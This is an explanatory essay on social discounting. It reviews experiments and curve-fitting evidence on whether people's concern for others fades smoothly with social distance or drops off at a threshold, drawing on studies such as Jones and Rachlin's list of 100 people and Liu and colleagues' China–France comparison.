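# Social discounting, and whether moral concern fades gradually or stops at a threshold

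## What gradual decline and a threshold would each look like

Social discounting is the tendency to give up less for people who are more socially distant. Most people would give up more money to benefit a sister than a colleague, and more for a colleague than a stranger. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount people would give up so that someone else could have $75 fell with social distance along a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

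Experimenters usually measure social distance by asking a participant to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them. A person's rank on that list is their social distance, written N. Strombach, Margittai and colleagues (2016), in *Gender-Specific Effects of Cognitive Load on Social Discounting*, explained this scale with a row of 101 icons. The participant was at the left end, the closest person at 1, a distant acquaintance whose name the participant might not know at 50, and a stranger met by chance in the street at 100.

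Some people, such as enemies, outcasts and members of despised groups, seem to get no concern at all. If concern declines gradually, the weight given to their welfare has shrunk to almost nothing. If there is a threshold, they lie beyond a point or category line where concern drops abruptly, possibly to zero. Both accounts predict that people will refuse to help them in most everyday situations, so we need some algebra to find where the predictions differ before we can test them against data.

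### The concern weight

Economists often write concern for others as a sum. Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016), in *Altruism in Networks*, use this form:

U = u(own payoff) + Σ α × u(other person's payoff)

The sum runs over everyone else, and each person's α is their concern weight, which is how much a gain to them counts in the choice relative to the same gain to oneself. At α = 0.5, a friend's gain counts half as much as one's own. Bourlès and colleagues assume that every weight lies between zero and one, which rules out spite and valuing another person's gain above one's own. Later experiments have found average weights outside both limits.

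The function u rises more and more slowly as a person gets richer, so an extra dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. Someone can therefore have a positive weight for another person and still give them nothing, so the absence of a gift does not show that the weight is zero. For example, if u is the logarithm of income, as is common, and the weight α is 0.1, a giver with $50,000 will give nothing to anyone who has more than $5,000. Above that line, a tenth of the recipient's gain in u is less than the giver's loss.

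In the same model, one set of friendships could produce either a gradual decline or a sudden drop. Suppose Ana gives Ben's overall well-being 0.3 times the weight she gives her own, Ben does the same for Carla, and no one cares back. Ben's well-being depends partly on Carla's, so Ana's weight for Carla is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, even if they have never met, and her weight for whoever Carla cares about at the same rate is 0.027. These weights shrink along the chain but never reach zero while it continues. If Ana instead cares only about Ben's own consumption, her weight for Carla is zero.

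### Four shapes

The weights might follow any of four patterns from the closest person outwards. The numbers in the table are invented to show where these patterns agree and differ.

| Shape | Close friend | Acquaintance | Stranger in own group | Outsider | Gain to the outsider that would justify giving up $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth decline that stays positive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Anything above $100 |
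| Smooth decline through zero | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | None; the chooser would pay $1 to cost the outsider more than $5 |
| Step at a category line | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.01 | Anything above $100 |
| Two-stage rule | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | None |

Under the two-stage rule, one first decides whether a person counts at all and then, only if they do, how much. This rule matches the smooth positive decline for everyone except the outsider. Beyond the close friend, the step matches the smooth positive decline only for the outsider. So an experimenter can't distinguish a step from a smooth decline by looking only at the outsider, or the two-stage rule from a smooth decline by looking only at friends and acquaintances.

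Some evidence suggests that concern can decline through zero and become negative. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) reports a study in which participants named ten people they knew, including two adversaries, and ranked them by closeness. The 30 participants who passed the attention checks then split hypothetical money with each person. The mean weight was 0.86 for the closest person and −0.86 for the most distant, so the average participant would have given up almost a dollar to take a dollar from the most distant person. But the most distant people on this list were people the participants disliked, whereas those on the usual list are people they hardly know. Strombach and colleagues told their participants to leave out anyone they had negative feelings about, so their curve had little chance of crossing zero.

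Dislike may not belong on the same curve as concern. In *A behavioral measure for spite*, Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues ran a social discounting task in which the other person was someone the participant disliked. In their first experiment, more than half of the participants gave up hypothetical money at least once to harm that person, and such choices generally became rarer as social distance grew. If concern fell along a single curve through zero into dislike, harm should become more common with distance. The pattern fits better with two curves, one for liked people and one for disliked people, both approaching indifference. The researchers suggest that different processes may govern generosity and spite.

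A small study in the Bolivian Amazon suggests a step at a category line. *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 Tsimane, an Indigenous people who live mostly by farming, hunting and fishing. The interviewer used pictures of rice bags to ask whether participants would rather have a certain number of kilograms or let another person have a different number. Among those who judged both a closer and a more distant member of their own community, the mean weights were 1.52 and 1.28. A Tsimane stranger from another community got 1.59, and a non-Tsimane stranger from the nearby market town got 0.65. Participants knew neither stranger, so the drop seems to follow the ethnic line rather than acquaintance. However, only 18 people judged the two strangers, a few very generous answers pulled the averages up, and the gap between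 the strangers was marginal by the usual test (p = 0.10).

### The price test

Refusing someone a coat on a cold night, as Qi and colleagues point out, is compatible with valuing one's own warmth slightly more than theirs and also with wishing them cold. To learn more, an experimenter has to change the price. The rule that Delton and colleagues use is simple. A person gives up their own amount when

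α > own amount ÷ other person's amount

With a weight of α = 0.01, any benefit above $100 to the other person justifies giving up $1. With α = 0.001, the benefit has to exceed $1,000. Zero weight differs from a tiny weight only in that no benefit is ever large enough. Someone with a negative weight also turns down every such offer, and will even pay to make the other person worse off. The American and Argentine students in the same research faced some choices that tested for this. In one, they could lose $6 or let the other person have $37, and anyone who took the loss revealed a weight below about −0.16.

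The experimenter fixes one amount and varies the other to find the crossover point, the amount at which the participant switches. A student who keeps $49 when a friend would otherwise get $75, but gives up $34 so the friend gets $75, puts a weight of between 0.45 and 0.65 on the friend's money. The American students averaged 0.62 for their closest friend and 0.34 for an acquaintance.

People who never switch are hard to interpret. The median weight of exactly zero for the non-Tsimane stranger is not clear evidence of the exclusion that a two-stage rule predicts, because the choices stopped at 1 kilogram for the participant against 10 for the stranger. Someone who still took the 1 kilogram had shown only that their weight was below 0.1, and Delton and colleagues entered it as zero because they needed a value. Most Tsimane also see people from the town as richer than themselves, and placing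 a low value on extra rice for a rich person produces the same refusals as giving that person a low weight.

A wider range of prices makes it easier to tell a small weight on another person's reward from zero, but it can't settle the question, since someone with a still smaller weight would also have refused every offer. Very large sums also cause a problem, because the rule treats $1 against $100 and $1,000 against $100,000 as the same choice, and Delton and colleagues warn that people may not. An offer that costs the chooser nothing is a better test. In the task that Strombach and colleagues ran, the smallest selfish reward was €75 for the participant alone, and the generous option was always €75 for each of the two people. Any positive weight favours the generous option there, and a weight of zero should leave the chooser indifferent, so stinginess alone doesn't explain why someone would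 reliably turn it down.

### In or out, and how much

The idea that concern has an edge is much older than these experiments. The nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky described benevolence as a circle that expands from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer (1981) built a philosophical argument on that image in *The Expanding Circle*. He argued that to justify an action to a group, I have to count my own interests as one set among many and give them no extra weight for being mine. Once I have done this for my own society, I have no good answer to why my society should matter more than another. By the same reasoning, the circle should expand to include every being able to feel pleasure or pain.

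In the equation's terms, Singer's circle is a step function. Everyone inside gets the same weight for similar interests, so a mouse's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human. Only things like trees and mountains are outside. On Singer's view, nothing that happens to a tree matters to the tree, so there is no payoff for a weight to multiply, whereas an excluded person has a payoff that the chooser ignores.

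Singer's argument is about where concern ought to stop. He grants that almost nobody gives strangers' interests the weight they give their own. Whether human concern actually fades gradually or stops at a threshold is a question about how concern works, and answering it would not show that either pattern is right.

*Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first studies of moral circles asked participants which beings they would include and which they would exclude, and that later work used graded judgments, including a scale with four zones of concern. Michael Aird's essay *Moral circles* (Convergence Analysis, 2020) gives reasons why a single line is too simple. It separates moral standing, which is whether a being's interests count at all, from how much they count. The two-stage rule depends on this distinction. A person might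 give one being less concern than another because they think it can feel less, because they think the same feeling matters less in that being, or because they are unsure whether it has standing.

Uncertainty about who falls within a threshold can make the threshold look like gradual decline in behavioural data. Someone who believes that a creature either matters fully or not at all, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it matters, may well act as though its moral weight were 0.25.

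Aird's other point was that distance has many dimensions, including kinship, time, species, intelligence, blame and even cuteness. One person may care about every animal alive today but hardly at all about people in the far future, while another cares about humans in all ages but no animals, and neither has the larger circle. Concern can also skip a group, covering ordinary people and farm animals but not criminals, who lie between the two on a chart of distance. Aird thought such a gap, which looks like evidence of a separate category, might only show that the chart lacks a dimension. If blame were added, criminals might sit at the low end of a smooth decline.

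### What people give, say and think they owe

Most of the evidence on weights comes from choices, which reflect more than care. Qi and colleagues describe the weight as the sum of everything that moves a person to help or harm, including norms and reputation. Among 73 Shuar, farmers and foragers in the Ecuadorian Amazon, Delton and colleagues found an average weight of about 0.45 for siblings, friends and acquaintances alike. The area had a long history of feuding and several people had just died there. Being generous to weak allies may help under those conditions, so the researchers do not conclude that the Shuar love all three equally. One participant gave more to a popular young woman because he wanted to become her friend.

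What people say they care about can conflict with how they behave. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an essay on how to define the term, contrasts John, a vegan who thinks animals' interests do not matter but fears that cruelty to them leads to cruelty to humans, with Mary, who thinks animals matter but eats them anyway. Only Mary's moral circle includes animals if it is defined by attitudes, while only John's does if it is defined by behaviour.

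People often think they owe others more than they give. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer reports asking his students whether they would have to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and then whether it would matter if the child were in another country. Virtually all agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. He then points out that they could save such children now, for the price of a CD or a night out. On the students' stated view, the concern weight for a distant child should equal that for a near one, but their spending does not reflect this.

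The same people can apply one standard to others and another to themselves. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* reports an experiment in which 61 participants chose between earning more money and causing fewer electric shocks, with the shocks going to an anonymous person on half the trials. At least a week later, they rated how much someone else deserved blame for taking the money in those same choices. Participants often blamed others for choices they had been willing to make themselves. A weight estimated from a participant's choices would therefore not match one estimated from their blame ratings, even though both would describe the same shocks.

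## A list of 100 people and the amount given up for each

The most widely copied measure of how concern fades comes from *Social Discounting*, in which Jones and Rachlin asked 310 students to imagine the list of 100 people, with a mere acquaintance at number 100. The students received a seven-page booklet. Each page covered one position on the list (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100) and offered nine choices involving hypothetical money.

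On every line, one option was $75 for the student and $75 for the person at that position. The other option gave money to the student alone, starting at $155 and falling by $10 a line to $75. Sharing therefore costs the student $80 on the top line and nothing on the bottom line, where the student gets $75 either way. Most people switch from keeping the money to sharing it somewhere in between.

The crossover point is the midpoint between the last amount a student keeps and the first amount they turn down to share. Suppose a student keeps $135 rather than share with number 10 on her list, but shares once the selfish option falls to $125. Her crossover point is $130. Sharing still leaves her with $75, so she gives up $55 for number 10 to have $75. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them, her concern weight for that person is 55 ÷ 75, or about 0.73.

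Jones and Rachlin plotted the amounts given up against position on the list and looked for a formula that would run through them. The best was a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + sN)

Here v is the amount given up for the person at position N, V is the height of the curve at zero distance, and s determines how steeply the curve falls. The fitted values were V = $83 and s = 0.052. Since 1 ÷ 0.052 is about 19, the amount falls to half of V at number 19, a third at number 38 and a quarter at number 58. Each further 19 places lowers the amount by less than the previous 19 did.

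| Position on the list (N) | Amount given up, from the curve | Concern weight (amount ÷ $75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $79 | 1.05 |
| 2 | $75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | $66 | 0.88 |
| 10 | $55 | 0.73 |
| 20 | $41 | 0.54 |
| 50 | $23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | $13 | 0.18 |

The obvious alternative to the hyperbola is the exponential, v = Ve^(−sN), which falls by the same proportion with each step down the list. It also fitted the seven points well, accounting for 97.0 percent of the variation (R² = .970), but the hyperbola accounted for 99.7 percent, leaving a tenth as much unexplained. Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* that the exponential usually predicts less sharing with distant people than participants offer.

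*Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a 2025 meta-analysis led by Paige Amormino, found the same hyperbolic decline across 44 samples, with an average steepness of about 0.09. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) gave the original 63 choices to 715 adults and compared how well a hyperbola, an exponential and a straight line fit the answers. The hyperbola fit best, with an AIC of 46,143, compared with 48,270 for the straight line and 49,022 for the exponential. AIC penalizes extra parameters, and a lower score is better.

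All three of those curves are smooth, as were both candidates in 2006. Such comparisons can show which smooth curve fits best, but nobody has included a curve with a drop in it, so the hyperbola has never been tested against one.

The ranks on the horizontal axis also give only an order, and the gap between numbers 1 and 2 may be very different from the gap between numbers 50 and 51. Safin and Rachlin (2020), in *A ratio scale for social distance*, asked people to estimate the distances and found that the estimates followed a power function of rank, with a median exponent of 1.9. On that scale, number 100 is about 80 times as far away as number 10, rather than 10 times. Stretching the axis this way changes the shape of any smooth decline, so whether a decline looks hyperbolic depends partly on the scale. An abrupt drop stays abrupt however the axis is stretched, so a threshold is more robust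 to the choice of scale than a hyperbolic shape.

### Past the hundredth person

A hyperbola never reaches zero, so it can be extended past the 100th person to estimate how much the average student would give up for everyone alive, though that estimate would be an extrapolation.

With the 2006 values, the amounts for the first 100 people add up to about $2,900. If a student could rank all 8 billion people on Earth, the amount for the last person would be about $0.0000002, but the total would be about $31,600. The people beyond the first 100 would together account for about ten times as much as the people on the list. The total grows without limit as the list gets longer, by roughly $3,700 each time the list becomes ten times as long.

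The data from the list of 100 people do not settle whether concern drops to zero for people beyond it. Extending a hyperbola past the list implies that nobody is excluded and that strangers taken together matter far more than friends. But these conclusions depend on the choice of formula, since a hyperbola never reaches zero.

The fits that Stegall and colleagues made show how much rides on it. Their 40 American students chose between $75 for another person and an amount from $85 down to $5 for themselves, again with imaginary money. The researchers fitted four curves to the median answers. Besides the exponential and the hyperbola, they tried a hyperbola with N raised to a power, and a "q-exponential", v = V / (1 + k(1 − q)N)^(1/(1 − q)), which becomes the exponential as q approaches 1 and the hyperbola when q is 0. Their fitted values imply these amounts:

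| Curve | AIC | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | All 8 billion people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 49.9 | $59 | $5 | Less than a billionth of a dollar | $2,400 |
| Hyperbola | 39.9 | $64 | $10 | $1.20 | $24,000 |
| q-exponential | 35.4 | $66 | $14 | $4.10 | $12 million |
| Hyperbola with N raised to a power | 32.8 | $67 | $14 | $3.20 | $1.3 million |

At both ends of the list, the last three curves are within a few dollars of each other. Over the whole of humanity, the highest total is 5,000 times the lowest. The best-fitting curve varied by student, with the hyperbola with a power fitting 14 of them best, the q-exponential 10, the plain hyperbola 9 and the exponential 7. On the exponential, everyone beyond the first 100 people together adds less than $200 to the total, and concern has in practice run out by person 1,000, even though the curve has no threshold.

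The task is also too coarse to check any of this. In the 2006 booklet, the selfish option falls in steps of $10, so the smallest sacrifice a student can register is $5, the midpoint of the last step. No participant could have shown a sacrifice of $1.20 for number 1,000, or one of a fifth of a millionth of a dollar.

A bigger objection is that some studies keep people the participant dislikes off the list. The list ends at an acquaintance or, in later versions, at a stranger. Strombach and colleagues did not require participants to name anybody at positions 50 or 100, so the answers there were about a type of person. In *Social Discounting under Risk*, the person at 100 is someone for whom the participant has neither positive nor negative feelings. *Little evidence that androstadienone affects social distance-dependent prosocial behaviour*, a pre-registered experiment on whether a scent compound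 changes generosity, asked participants to include only people with whom they had positive or neutral relationships. Strombach and colleagues set a similar rule, so the instructions are why the curve in such studies runs only from love to indifference.

In *Social Distance and Affection*, Clavijo-Alvarez, Krejci-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) asked Colombian students and young professionals to make a list without that restriction and rate their affection for each person on it from −100 to 100. Affection fell hyperbolically with distance, much as the amount of money given up does, but some participants gave negative ratings to distant people. A hyperbola with a positive V and a positive s can't fall below zero, so the curve that describes the other ratings can't fit the negative ones.

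Despised groups are missing because participants are told to think of the people closest to them, and a student who feels nothing for the members of some group can fill all 100 places without listing one of them. The smooth curve is therefore evidence only about how concern falls among the people a participant listed. A two-stage rule also predicts a smooth decline among people who have passed its first stage.

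### One smooth curve from many cliffs

The curve has a second weakness, which would remain even if the list contained everybody. It describes a group, and the amount a group gives up can decline smoothly even when no single member's does.

Suppose every student has a private cut-off. For anyone up to that position on the list the student gives up the full amount V, and for anyone beyond it, nothing. There is no gradual decline in anybody's head. The average amount given up for person N is then

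average = V × (share of students whose cut-off is at N or beyond)

Now suppose that this share happens to be 1 / (1 + sN). Then

average = V × 1 / (1 + sN) = V / (1 + sN)

which is the hyperbola that Jones and Rachlin fitted, exactly. With s = 0.052, the shares are not outlandish. About 95 percent of students would give to number 1, 66 percent to number 10, 28 percent to number 50 and 16 percent to number 100. Half of the students would stop before number 20. Some people would draw the line around their family, most somewhere among their friends, and a few would not reach it within the list.

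Cliffs aren't the only thing that can hide under this curve. Suppose instead that each student discounts exponentially at a personal rate k, and that the rates are spread across students so that low ones are common and high ones rare (an exponential distribution with mean s). Averaging over the students gives

∫ e^(−kN) × (1/s)e^(−k/s) dk = 1 / (1 + sN), with k running from 0 to infinity

and again the average is the same hyperbola, although not one student is hyperbolic. So the R² of .997, impressive as it is, can't say what any single student was doing.

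To check whether the group curve was an artefact of averaging, Jones and Rachlin fitted the hyperbola to each student separately. The median s was 0.051, almost the same as the group's 0.052, and the median R² was .866. If averaging had produced the group curve, one might expect the individual fits to look quite different.

The match in steepness is weak evidence, because fitting a hyperbola to a student with a sharp cut-off still produces a value of s. With seven positions on the list, someone who gives everything up to number 20 and nothing afterwards gets an s of about 0.04, and someone who stops after number 10 gets about 0.10. In the imaginary group where every student has a sharp cut-off, 49 percent would get an s of 0.04 or lower and 51 percent would get 0.10 or higher. The median would fall at the gap between those two values, as the real median does.

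The R² is more informative, because a hyperbola fits all-or-nothing giving poorly. Even with V and s both free to vary, the R² for an all-or-nothing giver can't exceed about .83 on the seven positions, whatever the cut-off. Cut-offs at 5, 10 and 20 give about .78, .76 and .73. The median student's R² was .866, so at least half of the students reduced their giving more gradually than a single drop from everything to nothing.

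Medians support the same conclusion. If every giver were all-or-nothing, the median amount for any person on the list would be either everything or nothing. With the shares above, it would be the full $83 up to number 19 and $0 from number 20. The median answers that Stegall and colleagues collected declined smoothly, which all-or-nothing giving can't produce, wherever each giver's cut-off falls.

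Many threshold patterns would still pass both tests. If someone followed the 2006 hyperbola down to number 20 and then gave nothing to numbers 50 and 100, a fitted hyperbola would still have an R² of about .92. The R² would be about .90 for someone who gave $80 to each of the closest five people, $40 to numbers 10 and 20, and nothing to anyone further away. Both fits are better than the median student's. The individual fits rule out the crudest kind of threshold for at least half of the sample. They don't show whether giving keeps declining gradually past the middle of the list or drops to zero somewhere after it, and the second is the kind of threshold that matters for exclusion.

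The same ambiguity affects comparisons between kinds of people. Nero and colleagues compared 288 adults who scored above the 95th percentile for their gender on a questionnaire measure of psychopathy with 427 controls. After adjustment for age, gender, income and reasoning ability, the high-psychopathy group's log k was higher by 1.56, which makes their decline nearly five times as steep. (Jones and Rachlin call this parameter s.) People who have given a kidney to a stranger have flatter curves than controls. These results fit a gradual fade that is faster in some people than in others, but a group with more people who stop early would also produce a steeper group curve. The individual scores don't settle the matter, because each reduces a person's seven amounts to one number, which can't be used to tell an early stop from a fast fade.

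### Whether the money is real

Economists tend to distrust choices about imaginary money because being generous with it costs nothing. In *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017) counted about 25 earlier social discounting experiments and found only two teams that had paid their participants. Strombach and colleagues paid out one choice at a tenth of its face value. The other team, Locey, Jones and Rachlin, compared paid and unpaid versions in 2011.

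That comparison involved 40 undergraduates at Stony Brook University in New York State. Each had to bring the names and postal addresses of the people at positions 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on their list. For each person, they made seven choices between $30 for that person and an amount for themselves, which ranged from $30 down to nothing. Half of the students knew that one of their choices would be paid out. At the end of the session, the student drew playing cards to select the person and the choice, and the experimenter mailed a money order to the recipient, with a note naming the student if the money went to someone else.

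The paid students discounted a little more steeply, with s at 0.065 against 0.052 for the unpaid ones. On the fitted curves, they gave up about $2 less at number 20, roughly $13 against $15. The difference was far from statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed around 1,400 students in each group to detect it. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so the small size of the gap is better evidence that payment matters little than the lack of significance is. The experiment also stopped at number 20, since few people can supply an address for number 100, so it can't show whether payment changes what people give at the far end of the list, where a threshold would be most likely. Strombach and colleagues used real money in a task that ran to number 100, but they had no unpaid group.

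Booysen and colleagues ran their own comparison with 117 undergraduates in South Africa and found weak evidence of a difference the other way, with paid students more generous. They suggest reciprocity may explain this. A friend who receives a real payment can often guess who sent it, and may return the favour or resent the size of the gift. Payment also seemed to change whom the students named. Paid students were more likely to put physically and psychologically close people near the top of the list, and to report greater distance from those further down.

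This second finding complicates any comparison of the curves, because paid and unpaid students may have been answering about different people. In the Stony Brook experiment, students chose the names before they knew whether they would be paid, so payment could not have affected whom they chose. Across the larger literature, *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality* found no evidence that real and hypothetical rewards produce different discounting.

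Imaginary money therefore seems a tolerable substitute for real money when estimating the average slope, but it may be worse for finding people who give nothing. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, ran an online experiment with 1,195 people in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. They expected real stakes to make the answers more uniform, but unpaid answers clustered around the equal split and paid answers were more spread out. The pattern held in a replication with 308 people and higher stakes. Their game had no list of 100 people, but if unpaid participants drift toward the answer that looks fair, an unpaid discounting task could produce fewer extreme answers and make a population with some outright refusers look more like a population of moderate givers.

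### Bigger sums and shared losses

The size of the hypothetical sum affects discounting more than whether the money is real. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, varied the amount going to the other person and found that people discounted larger amounts more steeply. The discount rate s was 0.06 for $7.50, 0.10 for $75 and 0.17 for $75,000. At person number 50, the amount given up falls to 25 percent of its curve's starting value with the smallest sum and to about 10 percent with the largest. Delay has the opposite pattern, with people discounting large future rewards less steeply than small ones.

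A person's concern weight for number 50 on the list is not fixed, and it seems to shrink as the sum grows. Delton and colleagues' warning about using very large sums in the price test therefore looks justified, since a large sum meant to reveal a tiny weight may shrink it. If a strict rule determined who counts, the boundary should stay at the same position when the sum changes, even if the slope inside it changes. Nobody has been able to check this, because the data cover only seven positions and the answers are averaged.

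The students in the experiment by Stegall and colleagues also made a second set of choices, in which they could either lose between $5 and $85 themselves or let the other person lose $75. Based on hyperbolas fitted to the median answers, the students would give up about $10 so that number 100 could gain $75, but about $16 to spare the same person a $75 loss. Over the whole list, the median area under the discount curve, which is larger when people discount less, was 0.62 for losses and 0.45 for gains.

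In the loss task, a participant who gave a stranger a weight of exactly zero would let the stranger lose $75 rather than lose $5 themselves. The selfish option in this task makes the other person poorer, whereas in the gains task it leaves them where they were. People who would not pay to benefit a stranger may still be unwilling to make one poorer, so a participant could seem to care about someone in the loss task but not in the gains task. However, the same students did both tasks, always starting with gains, so practice could account for part of the difference.

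The effect also does not appear in every study. Stegall and colleagues compared their results with two earlier studies. Takahashi had found similar steepness for gains and losses among 26 Japanese participants. Ishii and Eisen had found much steeper discounting for gains (0.45) than for losses (0.09) among Japanese participants, but no difference among Germans. Whether people count a distant person's losses more heavily than that person's gains seems to depend on the sample, and nobody has established why.

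### Sixty-three choices cut to seven

The full task is tedious because it has 63 decisions, nine at each of seven positions, and most are obvious once a participant has worked out where to switch. In *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task* (preprint 2024, journal article 2025), Amormino, Graue and colleagues cut it to seven items and tested the short form in two pre-registered studies with 993 people in total. The amount people gave up again fell hyperbolically with social distance. Scores on the short form correlated with scores on the full task at .67 in one study and .69 in the other. Both versions also correlated modestly with two other measures, at .13 with a personality trait called honesty-humility and at .17 with a scale of how far people identify with all of humanity.

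A correlation of .69 means that the two versions share a little under half of their variation. That is good enough for comparing large groups, which is mostly what researchers want the task for, and the shorter version should make it easier to recruit larger and more varied samples. It is less reliable for measuring one person. Neither version can help much with thresholds, because both use so few positions on the list. A participant who cares about everyone up to number 21 and no one after would give the same answers to all 63 questions as a participant who stops at number 49.

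## Relatives, friends and strangers in China and France

In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023) fitted several curves, including one that can become a step, unlike the smooth curves that Nero and colleagues compared. Liu and colleagues also recorded which recipients were relatives, so their data can show whether belonging to a category such as family changes how much people give at a given social distance.

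### Forty gifts per student

The students, 51 in Guangzhou and 51 in Lyon, each named a real person for positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on the scale of social distance. For each of these positions, and for positions 50 and 100, they divided five sums between themselves and the recipient, making 40 decisions in all. The sums ranged from 80 to 120 euros in Lyon and from 80 to 120 yuan in Guangzhou, and students could give any amount from nothing to the whole sum. At the end, the experimenters drew one trial at random and paid the student and the recipient a tenth of what the student had allotted to each.

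The students did not name recipients for the last two positions. Number 50 was someone the student occasionally ran into without knowing them, and number 100 was a complete stranger. The experimenters told the students that any money for these two would go to a charity project.

Free division avoids a common problem with lists of choices, where people switch back and forth and leave no clear crossover point. In *Putting a premium on altruism* (2018), Booysen, Guvuriro and colleagues gave 113 South African students ten choices for each of seven positions, and the students switched back and forth on 149 of the 791 lists.

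| Position | Recipient | Average share given, Chinese students | Average share given, French students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named person | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Named person | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Named person | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 5 | Named person | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Named person | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | Named person | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50 | Charity | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 100 | Charity | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The Chinese students gave significantly more than the French students at the first three positions, though with eight comparisons the difference at number 3 (p = 0.048) could easily be chance. The groups did not differ significantly at later positions, including number 100, even though the Chinese students said they felt closer to strangers and neighbours. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant greater distance, they placed strangers at 82 and neighbours at 47 on average, while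 the French students placed them at 98 and 71.

These shares do not directly measure how much weight the students gave each recipient's payoff. Giving away a euro always cost the student one euro, so someone who valued every additional euro equally would keep everything if their weight for the recipient were below 1 and give everything away if it were above 1. The students mostly chose something in between. If each person's payoff instead counts by its logarithm, the best share to give is α ÷ (1 + α), where α is the weight for the recipient. A share of 0.36 then corresponds to a weight of about 0.56, and a share of 0.07 to about 0.08. A share of 0.84 would mean a weight above 5, which is hard to take literally. A student who sends money to his mother may expect to get some of it back.

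### A curve that can turn into a step

The curve that can become a step is the constant sensitivity function:

v = exp(−(aN)^b)

*The Fragility of Time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007) introduced the function to describe how delay lowers the value of a reward, and Liu and colleagues replaced delay with social distance, N. Here v is the share given, and a and b are numbers estimated from the answers. When N = 1/a, aN equals 1, so giving has fallen to e^(−1), or 37 percent, whatever the value of b. The value of a therefore sets the distance at which giving reaches that level, and b sets how suddenly it falls around that distance.

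With b = 1, the function is an ordinary exponential. With b below 1, giving falls faster than the exponential at first and more slowly later. With b above 1, it stays high until near 1/a and then falls steeply. If a = 0.05, then 1/a is number 20, and the shares are:

| b | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 24% | 11% |
| 1 | 78% | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 0% | 0% |

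In the bottom row, the share for number 40 is e^(−256), which is effectively zero. Giving falls from 95 percent to 5 percent between about number 14 and number 23. As b increases, that range narrows and the curve approaches a vertical drop at number 20.

A very small b also produces something like a step, right next to the chooser. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the closest person gets 48 percent and the 100th still gets 31 percent. Ebert and Prelec describe both extremes as mental shortcuts. In the "extended present", everything inside a window of time counts equally and everything outside it counts for nothing. In the "present-future dichotomy", all future dates get much the same reduced weight. They thought the dichotomy fitted the evidence on time better. Applied to people, the first shortcut would give equal weight to an inner circle and none to anyone else, while the second would give everyone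 but oneself much the same reduced weight, whether sister or stranger.

How an experimenter asks the question can change b. Ebert and Prelec found that people became less sensitive to delay under time pressure, and more sensitive when they judged several dates, were told to attend to time, or saw the delay displayed visually. Each student in Liu and colleagues' experiment judged eight positions and saw each one marked on a row of 101 icons. If social distance works like time, this set-up may have produced a higher b than the same students show in everyday giving.

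### Steps in the average and in individuals

Liu and colleagues fitted each student's answers with the constant sensitivity function, the hyperbola and the beta-delta function, v = βδ^N. The economist David Laibson had used beta-delta for delayed rewards, which lose a fixed fraction of their value if they are not immediate, then shrink by the same proportion with each further delay. Applied to social distance, the function drops once between oneself and the closest other person, then declines exponentially.

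For the Chinese students, the constant sensitivity function fit best, with an average AIC of −65.0 per student, compared with −61.3 for the hyperbola and −59.8 for beta-delta. For the French students, beta-delta fit best at −67.5, and the other two were almost equal at −65.5 and −65.3.

The French result may have little to do with a drop in generosity between the self and the closest person. Nobody gave money at distance zero, and over positions 1 to 100 the beta-delta function is an exponential that can start at any height, whereas the constant sensitivity function has to start at 100 percent. French students gave their closest person only 67 percent on average, which favored beta-delta whatever the shape of the decline.

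The mean b was 0.932 for the Chinese students and 0.525 for the French. A b of 0.932 is close to an ordinary exponential, and 0.525 is close to the top row of the table, so neither average resembles a step. The curves through the average shares are even more gradual. Ebert and Prelec point out that plotting the logarithm of −log v against the logarithm of distance turns the function into a straight line with slope b. For the average shares, this method gives a b of about 0.55 for the Chinese students and 0.40 for the French. The fitting method may account for part of the gap between these values and the means, but averaging people who cut back at different positions also flattens the group curve.

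The individual values are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues estimate that b was above 1 for nearly half of the Chinese students. These students gave generously to their closest few people and then cut back faster. But giving still falls gradually when b is slightly above 1, and the spread of the values limits how sharp any student's drop can have been. The standard deviation among the Chinese students was 0.814. A single student with a b of 8 would have pushed it above 1, so no student had a b that high, and no more than six can have had a b of 3 or higher. Even at b = 3, with a = 0.05, giving falls from 95 percent at about number 7 to 5 percent at about number 29.

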